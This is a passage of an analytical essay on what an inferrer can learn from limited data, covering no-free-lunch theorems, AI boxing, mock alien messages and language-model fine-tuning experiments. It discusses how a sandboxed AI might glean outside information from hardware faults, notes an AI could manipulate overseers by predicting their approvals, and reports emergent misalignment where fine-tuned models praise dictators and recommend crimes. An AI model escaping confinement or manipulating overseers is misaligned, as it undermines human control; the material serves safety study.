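Both theorems are easy to check with three inputs and the labels 0 and 1. There are eight possible functions, which can be written as 000 through 111. Suppose the learner sees that the first two inputs both have the label 0. Only 000 and 001 remain, so any guess for the third input is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The same happens with any other pair of labels. A learning method makes one guess for each of the four pairs it might see, so there are 16 possible methods, and each is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

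The search theorem works the same way. Suppose the goal is to find an input with the label 1. Every search algorithm succeeds on its first try for four of the functions, on its second for two, and on its third for one. It fails on 000.

Feedback doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, then eats it and finds out. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting. Each way makes no wrong predictions in one history, one in three histories, two in three histories and three in one history.

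### The assumption behind the result

No-free-lunch proofs depend on a uniform average over all possible labelings. This average treats each label as a separate coin toss, so the labels the learner has seen have zero mutual information with those it hasn't. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

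A different prior changes the result. Suppose the two constant functions, 000 and 111, each have probability 1/4, and the other six each have probability 1/12.

| Labels seen | Functions left | Chance that the third label is 0, uniform prior | Chance that the third label is 0, constant functions favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
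| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A learner that predicts matching labels will continue is now right two thirds of the time, while one that predicts a change is right one third of the time. If 001 and 110 had the higher probability instead, their accuracies would be reversed.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains why he thinks the theorems still matter. He denies ever recommending a uniform prior and describes it as a tool for proving things about other priors. A method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the actual distribution of problems, and knowing only that this distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which method to use. Wolpert also proves that if one search algorithm beats another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

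Wolpert applies the theorems to cross-validation, which means testing several methods on data held back from training and choosing the one with the fewest errors. The teachers in Yudkowsky's story of the alien message test their students' models in a similar way. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method with the most errors, and it wins as often as cross-validation when averaged over all functions. Wolpert notes that scientists argue about almost every other assumption in learning but never about the assumption that cross-validation works better, although nobody has written down the prior that would justify it.

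Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because averaging uniformly over priors is an assumption that needs defending as much as averaging uniformly over functions did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution from which the universe's learning problems are drawn.

### Replies from simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter propose replacing the uniform prior with Solomonoff's simplicity prior. They prove that some method then has an expected error below one half, because the prior gives constant functions a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows. They call this result "extremely weak", since the advantage over guessing may be tiny.

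Their stronger result concerns a method that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the training data are a random sample, its error rate is at most about

2K / (nθ)

where K is the description length of the true function given the inputs, n is the number of inputs and θ is the share of them used for training. The approximation assumes that θ is small and the list of inputs is simple, and it leaves out some constants. For a 1,000-bit rule, a million inputs and a training share of 10%, it gives an error rate of at most about 2%. Like Solomonoff induction, the method is impossible to compute exactly.

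The condition about random samples is important here. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the inputs are the 16 binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and each number's label is its first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight numbers, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight of the others. If a coin toss decides which numbers the learner sees, it will very likely find the correct rule. (With only 16 numbers the outcome depends somewhat on the reference machine, but this matters less for longer lists.)

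Technical data are a skewed sample of human life. They come from the parts where people write code and design machines, and contain few cases of people being embarrassed or settling an inheritance. A learner could therefore find the simplest rule that fits all of its data and still be wrong about people, even if the world as a whole follows simple rules.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the uniform average in terms of compression. Almost all possible sets of labels are incompressible, so a uniform average is almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to find. They prove that if n labels are independent coin tosses, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor has an average surprise per label of at least

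1 − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

bits, where K is now the predictor's description length and c is a constant. A 10,000-bit predictor can therefore save only about 0.01 bits per label on a million random labels. That corresponds to being right about 56% of the time, and even this small gain comes from storing some of the labels.

Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on several tabular datasets and two standard image datasets, then used the networks to compress the labels. In most cases the compressed labels took far less space than random labels would need, even counting the network and the decompression program. They also rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks still learned the correct labels, and did so more easily than random ones. Language models also assigned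 higher probability to simple number sequences, even before any training.

These experiments undermine the idea that each subject needs its own specially designed learner. No-free-lunch theorems therefore give no reason to think that a learner good at physics must be bad at psychology. But the vision networks still had to train on airline data to predict delays. A general method can work in a new subject without containing any facts about it.

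### What the learner brings to the data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think learning needs a general assumption that the world is simple. They start from a weaker version of the theorem, which involves no averaging. In this version, any method that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another method does well. Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some simple string is one example.

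Many standard learning methods need a model as well as data. The model is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. Bayes' rule, for instance, gives no answer until somebody supplies a prior. Learning theory guarantees that, given a model, the method will do about as well as that model permits. Such guarantees are enough to justify preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, but they don't show that the model itself is a good one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that a preference for simple hypotheses can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

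For an inferrer with only technical data, the difficulty lies in choosing a model. A list of the world's grammars would give it a model that lets it infer a lot from little evidence. Without the list, it could use Solomonoff's prior. Wolpert objects that Lattimore and Hutter's use of this prior does not refute the theorems, because it simply assumes a particular distribution of problems. He is right, but that assumption is far more plausible than a uniform average over problems, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls absurd for any real situation.

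#### Where the world is close to uniform

Some facts about people nearly satisfy the theorems' assumption. Igel and Toussaint, whose work is quoted in *No Free Lunch Theorems*, show that the search theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. They argue that practical problems seldom have this property.

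A vocabulary comes close to the uniform randomness that no-free-lunch theorems assume. It assigns a word to each concept, and almost any rearrangement of the words would work equally well. If all rearrangements are equally likely, learning the word for one concept gives an inferrer almost no help in guessing the word for another, except by ruling out a word that is already taken. Pimentel and colleagues found that meaning barely helps to predict a word's sounds, which suggests that this assumption nearly holds across languages. Within a language there is more structure, because speakers build "firewood" from "fire" and "wood". The same world can therefore be highly predictable in its physics and almost uniformly random in its word sounds, so knowing whether the world is structured in general doesn't settle how much an inferrer can learn about a particular fact.

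### Does a confined AI see only noise?

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, uses a no-free-lunch argument to defend keeping an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It starts with Dalrymple's two precautions: developers train the AI only on data that meet his condition for carrying no information about its builders, and they remove its access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness. The post argues that the AI's only other clues would be random faults, such as those from cosmic rays, and that these would be useless for escaping because nobody can learn anything from a completely random world. It concludes that the AI has zero probability of learning virology, for example, unless people give it the data, and that the precautions needn't slow the AI down.

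The argument works for pure noise. If the faults are statistically independent of everything outside the sandbox, their mutual information with the outside world is zero, and even an ideal inferrer learns nothing about that world from them. This follows from independence and doesn't require an average over all possible worlds.

But a fault can be unpredictable and still carry information. Suppose a computer makes errors twice as often when its room is warm, and the room is warm half the time. A program that detects an error, perhaps by repeating a calculation, can raise its probability that the room is warm from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The post mentions hardware errors with a chance of 1 in 20 billion. If that were the average rate per operation, a trillion operations would produce about 50 errors, which would carry at most about 4 bits about the room's temperature. If the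 room were warm only while people were at work, some of this information would be about people, as with the microwave ovens at Parkes.

So faults could leak very little information, but the theorems don't show that they leak none. Developers would have to measure how the faults depend on the surroundings, or correct the faults before they reached the program.

The argument has a much larger gap in its treatment of training data. Useful technical data are highly structured, so a theorem about uniformly random data doesn't apply to them. They are safe only if they satisfy Dalrymple's condition, and human source code doesn't. The post's example of virology has the same problem. An ideal inferrer that knew the laws of physics could in principle work out a lot about which viruses are possible, even without any facts about biology.

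### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) give a no-free-lunch theorem about people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask whether a system that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could work out what the person wanted. This is hard because people make mistakes. A chess player who loses their queen may have blundered while trying to win, or may have given it up on purpose because they wanted to lose. Asking the player doesn't settle it, because the answer is more behaviour, and a person whose choices systematically worked against their goals might give a misleading answer.

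Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The complete behaviour is called the policy, π, so

p(R) = π

The system knows the person's policy π and has to find their planner p and reward function R. The paper's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π. A theorem from earlier work implies that, whatever the system does on the person's behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

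#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A simplicity prior avoids most no-free-lunch results, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it avoids this one. They construct three explanations that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always follows π, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
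| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

None of these explanations is useful for learning what the person wants, but all of them are short. A short program can compute the policy π from the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn π into any of the three explanations. Each explanation is therefore at most a small constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair, provided the programming language is reasonable.

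They also show that the correct explanation has a mirror image of about the same length. The mirror image reverses the reward function and changes the planner to reverse it back, so the behaviour stays the same. A system that accepted the mirror image and tried to help would pursue whatever the person least wanted, which is the outcome Kumar and Garrabrant feared from a misplaced minus sign.

The remaining step is the conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the three useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it has to include much detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for chocolate, and the explanation has to specify by how much. It must also classify this influence as a mistake, and a willingness to pay more for better chocolate as a preference. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements,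 and individuals change their minds. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour, despite a long history of trying.

#### The reply

One published objection is that this argument would also rule out finding the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with an initial state and laws that act on it. A useless alternative has an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. If the list has to be built from the real laws, this alternative is slightly longer than the real explanation, so its existence doesn't show that choosing the simplest explanation would lead to it. Similarly, the correct account of a person's goals and errors might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, even if it is extremely complicated.

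The reply also rejects the claim that the correct explanation must be longer because it contains more information than the policy. It argues that every explanation of a policy adds something to it, and that the shortest program for the policy might already contain the correct explanation. But it suggests that simplicity is probably insufficient for other reasons. For example, brains may not divide neatly into goals and planning.

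The reply succeeds against the conjecture, because nobody has shown that the correct explanation is far from the shortest, and the three arguments that it is are suggestive at best. But the reply doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Every reward function still fits the behaviour, and the mirror image still has nearly the same length as the correct explanation. Which of the two is slightly shorter, if either, could depend on the reference machine.

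Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a goal or a mistake and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that fairly simple ones may be enough.

Their theorem assumes the system has a complete record of what a person would do, but technical data contain only a small part of that record. A system with only technical data would face the same ambiguity about goals and would also be uncertain about behaviour. The ambiguity offers little protection against manipulation, because a system that can predict which designs an overseer will approve can exploit those predictions without identifying which approvals are mistakes.

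## How much have people recovered from messages of unknown origin?

Theorems about ideal inferrers don't show how quickly a reasoner could make sense of a small, unfamiliar file. Yudkowsky made the strongest claim about this in *That Alien Message*, where he wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. This claim is untested, but volunteers have tried to decode several mock alien messages.

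### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal set out to show that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong, or at least misleading. As titotal interprets it, the claim is that three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most probable theories, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable.

The post generously assumes that the AI can work out the image format. Two frames of a slowly turning apple could then show that the apple is three-dimensional, because points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge. A third frame could suggest acceleration. But later frames soon add very little, and a better camera doesn't necessarily help. For example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a Game Boy camera.

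The main objection is that the video contains almost no evidence for gravity as Newton described it. Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, yet two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, the gravity between the apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre. (The post's figure is about a tenth of that, because of an error in calculating the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder and could also push the apples together. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a purpose-built balance shielded from draughts to measure the gravitational force between two objects in a laboratory.

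The fall also has simpler explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, and the video can't show how the force changes with distance. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton is even harder to obtain. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about 1/2,000 of a degree. Finally, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with code that contains neither theory of gravity.

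#### What the replies add

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. That is a very weak claim for an ideal inferrer, since Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before seeing any frames, and what matters is how much. One reader argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for a reasoner fluent in the mathematics of curved space, and that how hard a law is to simulate doesn't show how simple it is. titotal agreed that it could look simpler to someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but pointed out that three frames don't supply that knowledge.

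A better reply is that the rest of the picture contains useful data too. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple's skin bend it. A reasoner might work from such effects to the laws of electromagnetism, and from those to relativity. On this view, the fall supplies only a minuscule fraction of the useful data. That is probably right, because a few numbers describe the apple's motion, while the light affects every pixel. But a webcam reduces light to three numbers per pixel, using filters whose properties the reasoner doesn't know. It would also miss most of the fine spectral detail that helped physicists.

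Even the fake pictures carry some information about whoever made them, though any hypothesis that includes the makers also needs bridge rules.

Another reader compared the problem to astronomy. Astronomers can use faint starlight to detect planets, work out what stars are made of and guess at the weather on distant worlds, but they can't tell where a planet's islands are or what its inhabitants find beautiful. In reply, titotal said that even these successes rely on physics that people learned through experiments on Earth.

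titotal is right that three frames would not come close to confirming general relativity. One of Yudkowsky's defenders declined to defend the three-frame claim, calling it irrelevant to the larger point. The astronomy comparison matters more for inferring facts about humanity, because the laws of physics alone don't determine a species' tastes.

### Mock messages and their solvers

The table summarizes the main decoding tests.

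| Test | Size in bits | Who solved it | Time to first solution | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's picture, 1962 | 551 | One of nine recipients, and later an engineer | About a year for the engineer | The layout of the picture |
| Heller's message, 2016 | 1,902,341 | 71 people, in 66 entries | One day | The pictures, units and answers to six questions |
| LessWrong contest, 2022 | 134,080 | One reader, building on others' comments | Two days | The complete generating rule |
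| Its harder successor, 2022 | Not stated | Nobody by May 2024 | None | No complete solution |
| A Sign in Space, 2023 | About 65,000 once extracted | A father and daughter | Just over a year | The generating rule and five chemical diagrams |

The astronomer Frank Drake sent the first of these messages to people who had attended a 1961 meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Its 551 digits fill a rectangle measuring 19 by 29, both prime numbers. In the right arrangement, they show a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen. According to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, only the engineer Bernard Oliver decoded it. He replied in binary with a picture of a martini glass containing an olive.

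Heller (2017) comments in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that Oliver clearly recognized the message as a picture, but that even an educated human could hardly have interpreted its contents. Drake later helped design the Arecibo message, a 1,679-bit picture that a radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent into space in 1974. Drake tried it on colleagues, and none of them could interpret it, according to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*

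#### Two million bits from a pretend civilization

The message Heller himself posted on social media in April 2016 gave readers much more help. It had seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page marked out the frame, the second counted from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third listed the first 757 prime numbers. The other four each had a picture with a length and a duration written above it in unfamiliar units.

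The picture on the fourth page showed a wave, and the length above it was the wavelength of the radio signal. Anyone who knew that wavelength, 66.3 centimetres, could divide it by the number on the page to find the sender's unit of length. The duration was that of the signal's 50-year journey, which gave the unit of time. The fifth page showed one of the aliens and gave its height and lifespan, which were 2.45 metres and 180 years in human units.

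The first correct solution arrived the next day, so at least one person quickly learned contingent facts about an invented species. But Heller had published six questions with the message, including one about the senders' typical body height, so the solvers knew what some of the numbers meant before they began. Heller acknowledges that it remains to be shown whether people would interpret the numbers correctly without the questions. Only nine of the 66 correct entries arrived before 7 May, when someone posted a spoiler online, and about half of the correct solutions drew on public discussion.

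One participant also read meaning into the page width, 359, because it is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller had not intended this, and had no reason to suppose that aliens would divide circles into 360 parts.

#### A rule with no meaning behind it

In the 2022 contest, a member of LessWrong posted a file with a story about an alien signal and gave readers two weeks to find a short program that would reproduce the file. Readers soon noticed that every 64 bits formed a number in the standard computer format. Many numbers were immediately followed by their negatives, and some were exactly half of earlier ones.

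These clues led to the rule. The program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and reads two neighbouring numbers, x and y. If both are between −2 and 2 inclusive, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds x/2 and moves on one place. The winning solution reproduced the file exactly. The puzzle's creator later thought it had been too easy, because the file used a familiar number format and included every step of the calculation. The numbers didn't describe anything, so there was nothing else to recover.

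The same person soon posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge*. Its program was about as long as the first puzzle's and used only basic operations, such as whole-number arithmetic, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The creator expected to be "shocked" if anyone solved it, and nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024, perhaps partly because many readers had used up their interest on the first contest.

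Both rules have short descriptions, so an ideal inferrer would find them from little data, but people found only the first.

#### A Sign in Space

On 24 May 2023, in a test led by the artist Daniela de Paulis, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message she had designed with a programmer and an astronomer. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract it from 4.8 gigabytes of raw radio data. They found an 8.2-kilobyte picture of white dots in five clusters.

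Participants soon suggested many ideas, including that the dots might represent molecules or a cellular automaton. Both of these suggestions were correct, but Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli did not find the right automaton until June 2024. They had spent thousands of hours on it, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

In *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, De Paulis quotes their explanation. The automaton divides the picture into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and rotates every block that contains exactly one dot by a quarter turn. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The diagrams last one step before the dots scatter again. Clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which have those atomic numbers, and single and double lines stand for chemical bonds.

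Running the rule backwards restores the original picture, so the scattered dots and the diagrams carry the same information. An ideal inferrer would gain nothing from the conversion, but the Chaffins needed it to understand the message. Ken Chaffin and a chemist friend found the diagrams obvious once they appeared. An alien chemist could probably have understood the atomic numbers too, though perhaps not the human convention of drawing bonds as lines.

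Participants still haven't agreed on what the senders meant by the five amino acids. ESA says they could be anything from a peaceful message to a recipe for destruction. This disagreement is only weak evidence that meaning is hard to recover, because there may be no single right answer. Green Bank Observatory's *A Sign in Space* quotes de Paulis as wanting to "foster multiple interpretations of the message".

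### Finding the layout by computer

A computer can do part of this work. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) try many possible layouts for a string of digits and estimate the description length of each. The Arecibo message makes a picture when its 1,679 digits form rows of 23. With any other row length, the parts of each shape don't line up, and the result usually looks more random.

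True description length is impossible to compute in general, so the method uses a substitute. It cuts each layout into small blocks, such as squares of 4 × 4 digits, and looks them up in a table of patterns that tiny computer programs print. A block counts as simple, and scores low, if many of these programs print it. The method then adds up the scores and looks for a layout whose total is unusually low. For the Arecibo message, the total drops sharply at a width of 23. In tests on six other images, the correct width was always among the three best candidates and ranked first for four of them.

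Noise is a serious problem. After Zenil and colleagues replaced 3% of the Arecibo digits with random ones, only a small dip remained, and it disappeared when they replaced more. When they enlarged every pixel into a 6 × 6 square, the method still worked with up to 60% of the pixels randomized. But the sender would have to do the enlarging, because a receiver can't enlarge a picture in both directions without already knowing its layout. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) discusses how senders can add redundancy to help a receiver.

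The result also depends on how the score allows for layouts of different shapes. In a newer test, described in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026), Zenil and Uthamacumaran found that a width of 11 had the best raw score. The correct width, 23, scored best only after they adjusted for shape. Someone who already knows the answer could choose the adjustment that produces it. To guard against this, they compared each width's score with its scores for randomly shuffled digits. Width 23 still stood out, by a margin that shuffled messages would reach about once in 200 searches.

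Finding the layout of a picture does not explain what it shows. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, asks whether a given shape might be an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

### Why structure is easier to recover than meaning

In most of these tests, people worked out a message's format or generating rule before they could say what the message was about, if they ever could. A format leaves regularities in the file, so a solver can check a guess by seeing whether it makes the file simpler to describe, or whether a program reproduces the file exactly. But a message's meaning depends on its connection to something outside the file.

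A solver might discover that a file contains one sensor reading per second but still not know whether the numbers are pressures in kilopascals or in pounds per square inch. Engineers who study unknown file formats can usually change one setting in the software that produces the files and see which bytes change. The receiver of a one-way message can't do this, and more data of the same kind may not reveal the units.

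Meaning is easier to recover when the message refers to something that both sides can observe. Heller's simulated alien message tied its unit of length to the signal's wavelength, and the dots in A Sign in Space matched atomic numbers. Technical data provide many links between a word like "bolt" and observable things, but few for "embarrassment".

#### Advantages the solvers had

Most of these messages were easier to decode than a random piece of foreign data because somebody wanted people to solve them, whereas programmers don't write code to teach strangers about human beings. Heller's message began with lessons in counting. A commenter under the harder LessWrong puzzle advised future designers to put a recognizable regularity in every layer of a message so that solvers would know they were making progress.

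The solvers were also human, like the senders, and often had a similar education. They recognized human number formats, pictures and chemical diagrams. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, where nobody has developed modern astronomy independently. The successes may therefore overstate what an outsider could recover, but they don't set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could.

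Readers of ancient scripts lack some of these advantages. The scripts' makers were human, but they wrote for their own purposes and in conventions that nobody remembers. Zenil and Uthamacumaran studied the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete with 242 stamped signs in 61 groups. After they allowed for position, each sign still carried about 0.7 bits of information about its neighbour. They also used the signs on each face to predict where the dividing lines fell on the other. Given a real boundary and a false one, their method would rank the real one higher 76% or 86% of the time, depending on the face.

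Their results were much weaker for khipu, the knotted cords that Andean peoples used to keep records. When the researchers hid which cord another cord was attached to, their method identified it correctly 8.75% of the time, compared with 7.87% by chance. Scholars understand many of the numbers that khipu record. Nobody can read the Phaistos Disc, however, even though humans made it and its structure is partly predictable.

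## What do language models infer that their training data do not state?

The volunteers who decoded mock alien messages drew on a lifetime of human knowledge. Experiments on language models allow more control, because researchers can choose the training data and check whether a model has learned something the data do not state. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

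### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about five places identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added. The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the statements identified them.

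After training the model on about 5,000 statements per place, the researchers asked it which city each code name stood for. Ten models, each trained with different code names, gave the right city 56% of the time on average. If their answers had not depended on the code name, the average could not have exceeded 20%. The models also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The questions contained no distances, so the models must have worked out the locations during training. The model essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 training examples in the prompt and did not let it reason step by step.

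GPT-3.5 already had information about where the world's cities are. Three accurate distances determine a point on a globe, so an ideal inferrer with the same information would need only a few stated distances. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, but their models clearly had far more evidence than the problem requires.

Another of their tasks shows that models can add up very weak evidence. The models saw individual tosses of simulated coins, some of which landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Each toss favours the true figure by only about 0.04 bits on average, and reaching 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The probabilities the models gave to the two figures correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. An inferrer looking for traces of people in code would have to combine weak evidence similarly.

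The models did much worse when nothing in the data named the hidden fact. In one task, two unnamed arithmetic rules generated all the examples, and the models identified the pair more often than chance, but poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both models are now old.

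Later experiments used less artificial data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as if it were from that century. The bird names only had to identify the period, because the model had already learned from human writing how people wrote then and what they believed.

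### From insecure code to villains

In the experiment most relevant to technical data, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to write code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

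When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The models likely responded to what the code implied about its author, since someone who secretly gives a user unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways.

Models that become misaligned after fine-tuning on code seem to draw on a human character they had already learned, rather than infer one from the code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that controlled the misalignment most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a similar set of patterns in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning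 reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. The stories are therefore a plausible but unproven source of these patterns.

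The insecure code therefore probably only had to select a character that the model had already learned. A model trained from scratch on only insecure code might learn to write more of it, but it would not praise dictators, because it would have learned nothing about them.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Data can also carry information about their author that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model could pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers or computer code. They called this subliminal learning.

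*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the sequences and ask about its favourite animal. In one of the paper's tests, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

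The effect can be fragile. It fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers in training. They also found no effect with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the student's weights (the values that training changes) instead of a small add-on. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did report an effect with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

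#### Why a shared starting point helps

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an idealized case in which the teacher and student start with the same weights and the student takes a single training step. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let Δₜ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let x be an unrelated input, such as a number sequence. The teacher's outputs on x shift by about J Δₜ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

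Δₛ = η Jᵀ J Δₜ

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δₛ · Δₜ = η ‖J Δₜ‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore always move either partly in the same direction as the teacher's did or at right angles to it, whatever x is about. If the teacher's change was a small step towards answering "wolf", the student's step also tends to make that answer more likely. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

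Some experiments fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, each teaching the other, and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. But a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of tests with small models and counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. The table shows how often this happened and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

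| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, though the gains were usually small unless the teacher and student were built from the same model. Such same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of from finished number sequences.

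Tang and colleagues also varied how much ordinary text the models had learned from. In the tests with probabilities, a student taken after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, but students taken after 4,000 steps did acquire it. A student apparently has to learn something from human text before it can pick up the trait.

#### Passing on something new

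The student could already express a preference for wolves. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether subliminal learning can also transfer new information. They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters, which could not have appeared in any human text, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The researchers removed all digits and anything related to the task from these responses, then trained a copy of the original model on what remained.

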